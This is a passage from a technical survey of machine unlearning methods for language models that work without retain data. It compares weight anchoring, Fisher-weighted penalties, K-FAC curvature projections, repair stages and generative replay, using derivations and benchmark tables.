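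In their test on Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, five requests reduced utility from 0.524 to 0.453 with ALKN and to 0.184 with NPO plus a retain loss, at almost the same level of forgetting. *WAGLE*, which also restricts the update to selected weights, hardly removed the first group. The overlap between the model's answers and the true ones fell only from 0.96 to 0.77.

Other teams have had mixed results with ALKN. In *FIT to Forget*, Llama-3-8B still scored 62.2 on MMLU and 57.1 on GSM8K after 300 requests with ALKN. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) tuned every method for the best trade-off, but ALKN still reduced the utility of a TOFU-trained Llama-3.2-1B from 0.599 to 0.004 in five requests. Results from three teams using different models and settings can't establish how reliable ALKN is, but they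 show that it doesn't transfer without careful tuning.

### Projection between requests

Belieni and colleagues propose Continual Orthogonal Projection, which prevents a new request from acting again on text that earlier requests have already removed. After each request, the method records the inputs that the forget text produces at every layer and stores their main directions as the columns of a matrix $V$. It changes the gradient $G$ of the next request to

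$$\tilde G = G\,(I - VV^\top)$$

so that the update doesn't alter a layer's response to the stored directions. The stored directions take far less memory than the gradients of past requests. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* does store gradients, in compressed form, and reports a better trade-off than plain NPO on TOFU.

The projection in the image experiments protects concepts that the model should keep, whereas Continual Orthogonal Projection protects earlier deletions. It can preserve general ability only indirectly, by preventing repeated updates in directions where earlier requests did damage, so it has no effect on the first deletion request.

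The table shows the 1-billion-weight model after five requests. The first figure in each cell measures how much the model still reproduces of the answers it was meant to forget, and the second measures utility. The original model scored 0.97 and 0.599.

| Forgetting loss | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.30 / 0.159 | 0.63 / 0.461 |
| NPO | 0.63 / 0.496 | 0.56 / 0.532 |
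| SimNPO | 0.65 / 0.463 | 0.69 / 0.517 |
| Training on refusals | 0.49 / 0.037 | 0.59 / 0.465 |

Projection improved both forgetting and utility only with NPO. With the other losses, the model kept more utility but also reproduced more of the answers it was meant to forget, so part of the utility gain may come from weaker unlearning. The projection itself needs only the earlier forget sets, but all of these runs also included a retain loss, so its effect without one is still unknown.

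The method can also handle only a limited number of requests. In these experiments, each request could reserve up to 256 directions per layer. If every request reserved the full 256, a layer with 2,048 inputs would have no directions left after eight requests, and later requests couldn't change that layer. Reserving fewer directions per request delays this but weakens the protection.

### Leaving the original weights alone

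The strictest form of anchoring freezes the original model completely. O3, the method in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, does this and trains a low-rank adapter, without retain data, to answer questions about the forgotten knowledge with "I don't know" or random labels. A penalty on the overlap between successive versions of the adapter, $\|A_{t-1}^\top A_t\|^2$, discourages new unlearning requests from interfering with old ones. A separate detector, trained on the forget data, measures how closely each question matches that data, and this determines how strongly the adapter is applied. If the detector classifies a question as unrelated, the user gets the original model's answer.

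General ability then depends on the detector's accuracy. In Belieni and colleagues' TOFU test, O3 kept a utility of 0.576, but the model still reproduced 0.84 of the answers it was meant to forget, presumably because the detector missed many questions about them. With real people from RWKU, O3 suppressed the target answers, but utility on Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.497 to 0.062. The original weights hadn't changed, so the detector had probably applied the adapter to questions that didn't need it.

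O3 suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls every query. If the company releases the weights, anyone can remove the adapter and recover the original model with all its knowledge.

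## Weighting the anchor by Fisher information

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) for continual learning in 2017. It replaces the uniform anchor with a penalty on each weight proportional to how much the old knowledge depends on that weight. Measuring this dependence normally requires the old data, so a forget-only method needs a substitute.

### Deriving the penalty

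Suppose a model has learned from old data and now has to learn from new data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of any setting of the weights in the light of both:

$$\log p(\theta\,|\,D_{\text{old}},D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}}\,|\,\theta) + \log p(\theta\,|\,D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}$$

The term $\log p(D_{\text{new}}|\theta)$ is the negative of the training loss on the new data. The term $\log p(\theta|D_{\text{old}})$ contains everything the old data imply about the weights, so a developer who knew it could discard the old data.

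For a neural network, this distribution has no usable formula. EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on the original weights $\theta_0$. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so

$$-\log p(\theta\,|\,D_{\text{old}}) \approx \tfrac12\,N\,(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0) + \text{constant}$$

where $N$ is the number of old examples and $F$ is their average Fisher information. If the old data determine a weight precisely, the Gaussian is narrow along that weight and $F$ is large. EWC keeps only the diagonal of $F$, one number per weight, and adds this penalty to the training loss:

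$$\Omega_{\text{EWC}} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

Setting every $F_i$ to 1 turns it back into uniform anchoring. The strength $\lambda$ absorbs $N$, and in practice developers tune it.

Unlearning runs the same rule backwards. The developer wants the distribution of the weights given the retain set alone, and gets it by removing the contribution of the forget set:

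$$\log p(\theta\,|\,D_r) = \log p(\theta\,|\,D) - \log p(D_f\,|\,\theta) + \text{constant}$$

Maximising the right-hand side means doing gradient ascent on the forget set with an EWC penalty, where the Fisher information covers all the training data. The combination therefore has a justification when the goal is to match retraining. If the forget term is also replaced by its quadratic approximation, the best change in the weights is

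$$\delta = (H_D - H_f)^{-1} g_f = H_r^{-1} g_f$$

Here $g_f$ and the curvature matrices are sums over examples. The formula divides the forget gradient by the retained curvature, so the weights move least where the retained loss curves most sharply. Methods with a different forgetting loss use the same penalty, but this justification doesn't apply to them.

### Estimating the Fisher information

The diagonal entry for weight $i$ is

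$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y|x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta_0}$$

To estimate it, a developer takes four steps:

1. Run the original model on a text that represents the knowledge to protect.
2. At each position, draw a next token at random from the model's own predictions.
3. Compute the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to every weight, and square each entry.
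4. Average the squares over all positions and texts.

The gradients must be squared before they are averaged, because they average to zero when the tokens come from the model. Many implementations use the true next token instead, a shortcut called the empirical Fisher. This can fail badly on memorised text, because the gradient is close to zero when the model predicts the true token with near certainty. The four steps need text but no labels. The result takes as much memory as the model.

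In the two-weight example, the correct weights are $F_a=100$ and $F_b=1$. With a weak penalty and long enough training, EWC ends at $a\approx0.01$, $b\approx0.99$, where the damage is about 0.495, the lowest possible for complete forgetting. Uniform anchoring ends at (0.5, 0.5), where the damage is 12.625, about 25 times higher. EWC keeps this advantage when the developer strengthens the penalty and accepts partial forgetting.

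Even a perfect estimate of the Fisher information is accurate only for small changes to the weights. Suppose a single weight sets the difference in score between two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.999. The Fisher information is $0.999\times0.001$, or about 0.001. If the weight moves until both answers are equally likely, the quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.02, but the true value is 0.69. EWC therefore protects confident knowledge too weakly against large changes.

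### Using the forget set

Estimating the Fisher information from the forget set, which a forget-only method always has, can remove the benefit of weighting the anchor. In the two-weight example, the predictions on the forget set depend only on $a+b$, so both weights get the same $F_i$. EWC then becomes uniform anchoring, and the damage returns to 12.625.

The shortcut can also be much worse than uniform anchoring. Suppose forgetting is complete when $a+10b=1$. The Fisher information computed on the forget set is then 100 times as large for $b$ as for $a$, so EWC penalizes changes to $b$ more heavily, although $b$ is the weight that should change. The model ends at (0.5, 0.05) with damage of 12.5, over a thousand times the 0.01 from uniform anchoring. If the condition is $10a+b=1$ instead, the forget set and the retained knowledge depend on the weights in the same proportions, and EWC finds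 the best solution, with damage of 0.25 against 0.49 for uniform anchoring. A developer without retain data can't tell which case applies.

*Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ren, Rammohan et al., 2025) uses this shortcut with models that classify the emotion in a speaker's voice. When a speaker asks for recordings to be deleted, the method trains the model to give them random wrong labels. To limit the damage, it also trains the model on 20 adversarial examples per forgotten recording and adds an EWC penalty with Fisher information from the forget set. Each adversarial example is a copy of the recording, altered slightly until the model assigns it a different emotion, and that emotion becomes its label.

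The table shows results on an Italian corpus with seven emotions. Each cell gives average recall on the forgotten recordings, where guessing yields 0.143, then recall on the remaining ones.

| Method | 10 recordings | 30 recordings | 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.857 / 0.997 | 0.964 / 0.998 | 0.963 / 0.988 |
| Random labels | 0.000 / 0.735 | 0.083 / 0.744 | 0.104 / 0.538 |
| With adversarial examples | 0.000 / 0.940 | 0.093 / 0.864 | 0.122 / 0.775 |
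| With adversarial examples and EWC | 0.000 / 0.968 | 0.036 / 0.943 | 0.139 / 0.791 |
| Random labels and remaining data | 0.000 / 0.923 | 0.119 / 0.964 | 0.106 / 0.984 |

The version with EWC kept more of the remaining knowledge each time, but the experiment doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The adversarial examples could differ from the originals by up to 0.7 without EWC but only 0.1 with it, and Ren and colleagues found that larger alterations slightly reduced performance. They didn't test EWC alone or compare Fisher weights with uniform ones at the same level of forgetting. On an English corpus with a different speech model, adding EWC to gradient ascent and adversarial examples lowered recall on the remaining recordings from 0.788 to 0.772 when 30 were removed.

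The description of the penalty is also ambiguous. Ren and colleagues apply an "inverse square-root weighting" to the Fisher estimates, but also say that more important weights receive stronger constraints. An inverse weighting would instead put the weakest constraints on the weights that the forget set depends on most. The ambiguity matters because, in the example with $a+10b=1$, the inverse version causes damage of about 0.005, compared with 12.5 for ordinary EWC.

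A model retrained without the 100 deleted recordings still recognised the emotion in 96% of them, because it had learned the emotions from other people's recordings. Forcing accuracy on the deleted recordings down to chance therefore removes more than they contributed, and this goal probably causes some of the damage.

### Inferring the retained curvature

Ahmed and colleagues try to recover the retained curvature from the model and the forget set. They assume that training reached an exact optimum, where the total gradients on the retain and forget sets cancel. For a small random change $\delta$ in the weights, the retained loss then changes by

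$$\Delta L_r \approx -g_f^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_r\,\delta$$

A developer can compute $g_f$ from the forget set, so they could solve for $H_r$ if they knew $\Delta L_r$ for enough random changes. Because $\Delta L_r$ is unknown, Ahmed and colleagues substitute the change in the forget loss, $\Delta L_f$, and look for the best-fitting matrix with no negative curvature.

Because of the substitution, the method recovers the curvature on the forget set, $H_f$, given enough random changes. Each change $\delta$ alters the forget loss by $g_f^\top\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H_f\delta$. Since $\delta$ is as likely as its opposite, the gradient terms don't affect the best fit, which is $H_f$. This is a good estimate of $H_r$ if the forget set is a random sample of the training data, but not if it is everything about one subject. In the two-weight example, the penalty would be proportional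 to $(a+b)^2$, which is constant on the line $a+b=1$ and so gives no guidance there.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that the error in their estimate is at most $2\epsilon\sqrt{d}/(2+d)$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap between $\Delta L_r$ and $\Delta L_f$. This bound shrinks as $d$ grows only if $\epsilon$ stays fixed, and their suggestion that the estimate should improve in large models relies on this shrinking. If the two curvatures differ by $c$ in every direction, random changes of the size they analyse make $\epsilon$ about $cd/2$ or more. The bound is then about $c\sqrt{d}$, which is as large as the full difference between the two matrices.

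Their experiments used randomly chosen forget sets, which are the favourable case. They trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images, using features from a pretrained network. After they deleted 5% of the images, accuracy on the rest was 74%, the same as with retraining. Accuracy was 71% after deleting 10% and 60% after deleting 15%, compared with 74% and 75% for retraining. In the 10% case, increasing the number of random changes from 500 to 1,000 closed the gap, while gradient ascent reached only 53%. The theory assumes a convex loss, which a linear classifier has and a language model doesn't. For deep networks, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the last few layers with a linear approximation. A full curvature matrix for billions of weights would also be far too large to store.

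Surrogate data avoid the need to infer one curvature from the other. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* computes the average curvature $H_s$ on a substitute dataset and subtracts the share that belongs to the $m$ deleted examples out of $n$:

$$\hat H_r = \frac{nH_s - mH_f}{n-m}, \qquad \delta = \frac{m}{n-m}\,\hat H_r^{-1}g_f$$

This is the earlier Bayesian update, with $g_f$ and the curvatures now written as averages, except that $H_s$ replaces the curvature on the original data. The method then adds Gaussian noise proportional to an upper bound on the distance from the retrained weights. The bound grows with the total variation distance between the two data distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event.

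The guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, meaning its curvature never falls below a positive minimum $\alpha$. It also requires a maximum curvature $\beta$ and a known distance between the distributions, although the paper offers a heuristic for estimating the distance. The bound applies only while $m\beta<n\alpha$. If $\beta$ is 100 times $\alpha$, as in the two-weight example, the bound covers only deletions of less than 1% of the data.

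Beyond that limit, the subtraction can produce a negative curvature estimate. Suppose $n$ is 1,000 and $m$ is 10, and that in some direction the deleted examples have a curvature of 100 while the surrogate has only 0.5, because it contains little similar material. The estimated retained curvature is then about −0.5, and the update moves the weights the wrong way. A language model's loss is not strongly convex, and people working with one rarely know how much public text differs from the private training corpus, so the formula is useful for language models only as a heuristic.

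### Using generic text

The simplest substitute is a sample of ordinary text. In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this on models learning new skills. They measured curvature on just 256 examples of web text, then fine-tuned two open models, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-2-7B, on mathematics or programming while blocking weight changes in the directions of highest curvature.

Each cell of the table shows average performance on the new skill, followed by the average on three tests of general knowledge, including MMLU. Replay means mixing the same web text into the training data.

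| Method | Gemma, mathematics | Gemma, code | Llama, mathematics | Llama, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 / 24.2 | 7.1 / 24.2 | 0.0 / 45.6 | 15.9 / 45.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3 / 18.1 | 20.0 / 21.6 | 36.0 / 31.7 | 38.5 / 40.4 |
| Replay | 21.6 / 14.4 | 19.1 / 23.1 | 36.6 / 42.5 | 40.3 / 40.8 |
| CurvDelta | 21.2 / 22.9 | 19.7 / 23.7 | 34.7 / 41.8 | 40.5 / 44.4 |

A small sample of web text was enough to protect most of the general knowledge, even though it could have contained only a tiny fraction of the tested facts. Replay did slightly better than CurvDelta on both measures when Llama learned mathematics, but worse on general knowledge in the other three cases.

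This doesn't establish that web text is enough for unlearning, because Xiao and colleagues estimated the curvature for TOFU and MUSE from each benchmark's retain set. In one experiment, they varied the sample from a quarter to four times the size of the forget set and found little effect on the results. A small retain sample may therefore be enough, but the experiment didn't test samples from other sources. Web text contains nothing about TOFU's invented authors, and the examples most at risk are those closest to the forgotten ones.

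### Why one number per weight can mislead

A diagonal estimate also leaves out how weights interact. Suppose the retained loss in a two-weight model is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ with

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}50.5 & 49.5\\ 49.5 & 50.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and forgetting is complete when $a=1$. Both diagonal entries are 50.5, so EWC sees no reason to move $b$ and ends at (1, 0), where the damage is 25.25. But the large off-diagonal entries mean that lowering $b$ cancels most of the effect of raising $a$. With the full matrix, the best solution is about (1, −0.98), and the damage is only 0.99.

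The curvature here is 100 when both weights move together and 1 when they move in opposite directions. These are the curvatures from the original example, with their directions rotated by 45 degrees. This could happen in a neuron with two inputs that are nearly always equal, where raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output almost unchanged.

Computing the interaction between every pair of weights is impractical in a language model. A single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its Fisher matrix would have about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries.

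### K-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, keeps many of these interactions at a manageable cost. Let $h$ be the input to a layer at one position in the text, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weight matrix is then the product $gh^\top$. K-FAC assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the output gradients, so the layer's Fisher matrix splits into two small ones:

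$$F_W \approx \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

The Kronecker product, written $\otimes$, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the two factors have 33.6 million entries in total, only twice the number of weights in the layer.

The factors also make it easy to find the steep and flat directions. Each factor has perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures the factor's strength in that direction. Combining an eigenvector $u_i$ of the output factor with an eigenvector $v_j$ of the input factor gives a change to the weight matrix, $u_iv_j^\top$, whose curvature is the product of their eigenvalues.

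K-FAC would solve the example with the correlated inputs, because $\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ includes the off-diagonal entries. It would miss the same interaction between weights in different layers, since it treats each weight matrix separately. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) compared K-FAC with the exact curvature in an image classifier small enough to compute both. The exact curvature preserved performance on the old task best, and K-FAC came close with much less computation.

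### From a penalty to a projection

EWC heavily penalizes movement in steep directions, but a large enough gradient from the forgetting loss can still move the weights along them. CrispEdit, a method for changing facts in a language model, blocks updates in the steepest directions completely. It ranks directions by curvature, finds the smallest group that accounts for a chosen share of the total curvature (such as 90%), and removes the part of every gradient that lies in those directions.

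In the original two-weight example, $a$ accounts for 99% of the curvature. Blocking updates to $a$ leaves only $b$ free to change, and the model ends at (0, 1) with damage of 0.5, almost the minimum. With a projection, the developer doesn't have to balance a penalty against the forgetting loss, which is useful when nobody can measure retained loss. But if the target and the retained knowledge depend on the same combination of weights, a projection prevents forgetting, whereas a penalty still allows it with some damage to the retained knowledge.

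Ikram and colleagues measure the change in behaviour with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part of the change in loss, so the quadratic approximation works even if the gradient isn't zero at the start. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions is one example. This measure suits a developer who wants behaviour to stay the same. But the gradient term still affects the retained loss, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small increase in that loss.

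They prove that methods which only protect a layer's responses to stored inputs rule out more changes than a zero-curvature constraint would. Any change that preserves all those responses has zero curvature, but so do many others, because part of a layer's output has no effect on later layers. The result applies to the input projections that Belieni and colleagues used between deletion requests.

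CurvDelta differs from CrispEdit in two ways. It selects the steep directions separately for the inputs and the outputs of each layer, and writes the weight change as

$$\Delta W = P_{\text{out}}\,M\,P_{\text{in}}$$

where $M$ is the matrix that training adjusts and the two projections remove the steep output and input directions. This takes less memory than ranking every pair, but also closes some pairs that are flat because one eigenvalue is very small. The other difference is that the projection acts on the total change, whereas CrispEdit projects each gradient and then passes it to the optimiser. Adam's rescaling can then undo the projection. If the permitted direction changes one weight ten times as much as another, for example, Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount. With the same projections, CurvDelta's version preserved more utility than projecting the gradients,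 at similar suppression of the forgotten answers.

Let $\kappa$ be the highest curvature that remains in a layer after projection. Under the quadratic and K-FAC approximations, CurvDelta limits the damage to

$$L_{\text{pres}} \le \tfrac12\sum_{\text{layers}}\kappa\,\|\Delta W\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{pres}}$ is the average KL divergence from the original predictions on the retain sample. Distance therefore still matters, but the multiplier is much smaller. In tests on TOFU, this bound and the measured divergence rose and fell together across settings, although the quadratic model gave much smaller values than the real divergence. The formula is therefore better for comparing settings than for predicting how much damage a given one will do.

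Xiao and colleagues used SimNPO for the main unlearning results, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TOFU and Llama-2-7B on MUSE's books. CurvLoRA is a version of CurvDelta that trains a low-rank adapter. All figures are percentages.

| Method | TOFU: probability of forgotten answers | TOFU: utility | MUSE: verbatim recall | MUSE: retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.2 | 62.7 | 99.7 | 69.1 |
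| Retrained model | 10.6 | 64.6 | 14.2 | 68.6 |
| Full training | 14.4 | 38.9 | 23.3 | 46.8 |
| Low-rank adapter | 18.2 | 64.6 | 31.6 | 53.4 |
| CrispEdit | 16.9 | 42.0 | 14.3 | 53.8 |
| CurvLoRA | 3.4 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 57.6 |
| CurvDelta | 6.5 | 63.2 | 11.6 | 55.8 |

On TOFU, CurvDelta suppressed the forgotten answers more than full training did and lost none of the original utility. An ordinary low-rank adapter also kept its utility, so for adapters the projection mainly improved forgetting. The results were weaker on MUSE, where CurvDelta lost about a fifth of the retained knowledge. That doesn't fit the paper's description of retention as close to retraining.

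With gradient ascent and a retain loss, full training reduced TOFU utility to zero, while CurvDelta's projection kept it at 65.5. The model's answers to the forgotten questions still looked nothing like a retrained model's, so the projection preserved utility but did not fix the forgetting loss.

To test whether curvature was responsible, Xiao and colleagues confined training to random directions or to the steepest ones, keeping the number of dimensions the same. At the highest learning rate, both versions lost utility and still forgot less than the version that used flat directions. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of directions matters, not just their number. However, all of this evidence depends on retain data.

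### Repairing what curvature misses

In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) combine curvature with a repair stage in a method called Propose-Then-Project Unlearning (PTP-U). It first calculates small edits that weaken the target knowledge while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible, by K-FAC's estimate. In the two-weight example, this would give (0.01, 0.99). PTP-U then trains the model to restore its original predictions on text unrelated to the target, and rejects any update that brings the target knowledge back above a fixed limit. "Project" refers to this repair, not to projection onto a subspace of flat directions.

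The table shows what each part contributed when PTP-U removed hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The WMDP column averages biology and cybersecurity.

| Version | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0 | 68.4 |
| Full method | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| Without repair | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| Without the initial edits | 34.3 | 60.3 |
| Repair without limits on the target | 44.6 | 64.8 |

The curvature-guided edits alone lowered the MMLU score by 10.5 points. Repair, which trains directly on the model's predictions, recovered 5.9 of those points with no loss of forgetting. More than half of the damage was therefore unnecessary, though curvature could not prevent it. Removing the limits recovered one more point but also brought back much of the hazardous knowledge.

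Outdated curvature caused part of the damage. PTP-U edits a layer's attention weights first, which changes the inputs to the feed-forward weights it edits next. Recalculating the curvature between the two edits lowered the WMDP score from 32.1 to 29.0 and raised the MMLU score from 61.8 to 63.8. EWC and CurvDelta calculate curvature only once, at the original weights.

Chen and colleagues' method, PTP-U, needs unrelated text for both the curvature estimate and the repair, so it can't run on the forget data alone. Text generated by the original model might work instead, but Chen and colleagues don't test that in their ablations.

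### The objection from superposition

Neural networks can represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature an overlapping combination of neurons, which is called superposition. A single weight may then help with grammar, chemistry and recalling a person's birthday. Critics of EWC can therefore argue that the importance of an individual weight means very little.

Suppose that a layer has 1,000 weights and that its curvature is 100 in ten directions and 1 in the other 990. If each direction mixes all the weights evenly, every diagonal entry of the curvature matrix is 1.99. EWC then gives every weight the same penalty, just as uniform anchoring does, but still requires estimating the Fisher information. That penalty underestimates the curvature in the ten steep directions by a factor of about 50.

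K-FAC avoids much of this problem because it measures combinations of weights. The ten steep directions could still show up clearly in its factors, and CurvDelta's comparison with random directions suggests that the directions K-FAC finds are informative. But superposition can also span several layers, and K-FAC doesn't measure combinations of weights across layers.

### What the flat directions contain

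A more troubling objection is that directions with low average curvature may still hold valuable knowledge. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tested this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They used K-FAC on about 20 million tokens of training text to split the weight matrices of the open model OLMo-2 7B into components ordered by curvature. In three late layers, they kept the steepest components, which accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They measured how much of its original performance the model kept.

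| Task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to mathematics was narrow. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Factual accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds of facts. It fell by 78% on the names of company chief executives, but changed by only a few points on common facts such as a country's largest city.

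Like the retained couches, rare knowledge looks flat because it barely affects the average curvature. Suppose one executive's name matters on one token in a million, where its curvature is 1,000. It adds only 0.001 to the average, while a grammar rule with a curvature of 1 on every token adds 1. EWC, CrispEdit and CurvDelta therefore do little to protect the executive's name from change.

Merullo and colleagues caution that flat directions may contain precise mechanisms for arithmetic as well as memorised answers, and that K-FAC's smallest eigenvalues are hard to estimate.

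One reply is that deleting every flat component is far more drastic than training within the flat directions. A layer has millions of these directions, and unlearning a few facts may require only small changes in some of them. Fine-tuning results support this: when Llama-2-7B learned mathematics, its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 64.4% to 44.9% with ordinary training but only to 58.7% with CurvDelta. CrispEdit's evaluation included GSM8K, and the average loss across general tests was below 1%.

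That reply is weaker for unlearning because the forgetting loss pushes specifically towards the flat directions that hold the target, and similar facts are likely to use some of the same directions. The main unlearning results for CurvDelta and PTP-U include no arithmetic test, so they don't show whether arithmetic survives.

The same finding may also explain why the model can still forget under the projection. If rare facts are stored mostly in flat directions, they can be removed even when updates along steep directions are blocked. A broad capability, such as general competence in biology, may depend more on steep directions, and the projection would then make it harder to remove.

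Another option is to change the sample used to measure curvature. If arithmetic makes up 0.1% of the text, raising its share to 10% multiplies its contribution to the average by 100. The developer has to choose which skills to upweight and find text that exercises them. Without retain data, they can generate the text with the original model. Selective Amnesia, an unlearning method for image generators, already combines EWC with replay of generated examples.

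## Replaying synthetic data in place of retain data

Fisher-weighted penalties use text only to estimate which weight changes do harm. Replay mixes the text into the training data, so a decline in ability on that text directly raises the training loss. If the developer has no retain set, the original model can generate the text. Continual learning researchers call this generative replay, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2017 to train classifiers without storing old examples.

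### The procedure

For a language model, the developer does the following:

1. Collect prompts, which the original model can also write.
2. Let the original model answer each prompt, sampling from its own predictions.
3. Discard texts that contain the target knowledge.
4. Train on the remaining texts alongside the forgetting loss.

Step 4 can treat the sampled answers as ordinary training text, or use a KL divergence to hold the model's whole next-token distribution fixed. The two are closely related. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$ from the original model $\pi_0$,

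$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\big) + H\big(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ doesn't depend on the new weights, so both losses have the same gradient on average. The KL version is less noisy because it uses the probability of every possible token instead of one sampled token. This equality no longer holds if the model always picks its most likely token in step 2, or if another model rewrites the answers. Ordinary training on those answers then changes the model's behaviour instead of preserving it.

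For small weight changes, the KL loss acts like an EWC penalty that uses the full Fisher information on the replay prompts, so it accounts for interactions between weights. Unlike EWC's quadratic formula, it also remains accurate for large changes. However, it takes more compute because the model has to process replay texts throughout training.

Replay protects only the abilities that the prompts elicit. Text generated from just a start-of-text marker protects whatever the model writes most often. A chat model given the marker that opens a user's turn writes instructions, probably similar to those in its training data. Prompts on a list of topics can protect rare skills, but only those on the list. The answers don't have to be correct, because the aim is to preserve the model's original behaviour.

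In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) compared sources of replay data while fine-tuning Llama-3-70B-Instruct on medical questions. They generated 100,000 instructions by prompting with an empty user turn, then kept the best of nine answers to each from three models. With this data as replay, the fine-tuned model averaged 39.2 on four general tests, compared with 39.0 before fine-tuning. The eight public instruction datasets they tried as replay gave averages from 35.9 to 38.8.

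A simpler version, in which the model answered its own instructions once, is closer to forget-only unlearning. It averaged 38.8, no better than the best public dataset. On hard mathematics, however, it scored 23.1, compared with 23.3 for the original model and between 15.4 and 22.3 with the public datasets. These results cover one model and one medical dataset, and Ding and Wang report no run without replay.

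### Selective Amnesia

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, brought generative replay to unlearning in image generators. Their method minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(x|c_f)\big] \;+\; \Omega_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{c_r,\;x\sim p_0(\cdot|c_r)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|c_r)\big]$$

Here $c_f$ is the concept to forget, $c_r$ is a concept to keep and $p_0$ is the original model. The first term trains the model to generate images from a surrogate distribution $q$ when prompted with the forgotten concept. The middle term is the Fisher-weighted penalty. The last term replays images that the original model generated before unlearning. The Fisher information also comes from generated images, so the method needs none of the training data.

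The surrogate solves a problem specific to these generators. Training can compute only a lower bound on an image's log-probability, and lowering that bound doesn't guarantee that the probability falls. When Heng and Soh tried to remove handwritten zeros this way, the model still drew zeros and drew the other digits worse, even with replay. Raising the probability of surrogate images instead avoids the problem. The surrogates were random pixels for digits and small photographs, and generated pictures of "a middle aged man" for the name "Brad Pitt" in Stable Diffusion.

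They tested the other two terms by removing airplanes from a model trained on CIFAR-10. In the table, $\lambda$ is the strength of the EWC penalty. FID measures how much the generated images of the other nine classes differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), and recall measures how much of the real images' variety they cover. The last column is the probability that a separate classifier assigns to "airplane" when the model is asked to generate one.

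| Version | FID | Recall | Airplane probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.67 | 0.788 | 0.979 |
| Replay, $\lambda=10$ | 9.08 | 0.767 | 0.156 |
| Replay, $\lambda=100$ | 8.33 | 0.758 | 0.235 |
| Replay, $\lambda=1$ | 19.3 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| No replay, $\lambda=10$ | 126 | 0.268 | 0.737 |

The EWC penalty alone failed to protect the nine classes. Replay with a weak penalty preserved image quality much better, though FID still doubled. Both terms therefore helped, and replay helped more. However, Heng and Soh kept all other settings fixed, so a stronger penalty might have done better without replay. They also never removed the penalty entirely.

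The airplane probability at $\lambda=1$ is puzzling, because a weaker anchor should make forgetting easier. The classifier may be unreliable on badly degraded images.

Replay also reduced variety slightly. On STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, recall fell from 0.796 to 0.713. Heng and Soh suspect that 5,000 generated images were too few.

CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so the replay set could cover everything the model was supposed to keep. Stable Diffusion has no such list of concepts, and removing one celebrity slightly changed the pictures of other celebrities with similar attributes. A language model is more like Stable Diffusion in this respect.

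### Self-synthesised rehearsal

The language-model precedent comes from continual learning. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) prompt a base model with two examples of an old task to generate a new one. The latest version of the model then rewrites the new example's answer so that it reflects the model's current knowledge. Finally, they cluster the results and keep those closest to the centre of each cluster.

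After Llama-2-7B was trained on five tasks in succession, its average score across all five was 17.7 without rehearsal and 52.6 with it, almost the same as the 53.1 from learning all five together. Uniform anchoring reached 29.2, and EWC reached 15.9, which is worse than no protection. The performance of both penalties depends heavily on their strength, so one result for each doesn't settle the ranking.

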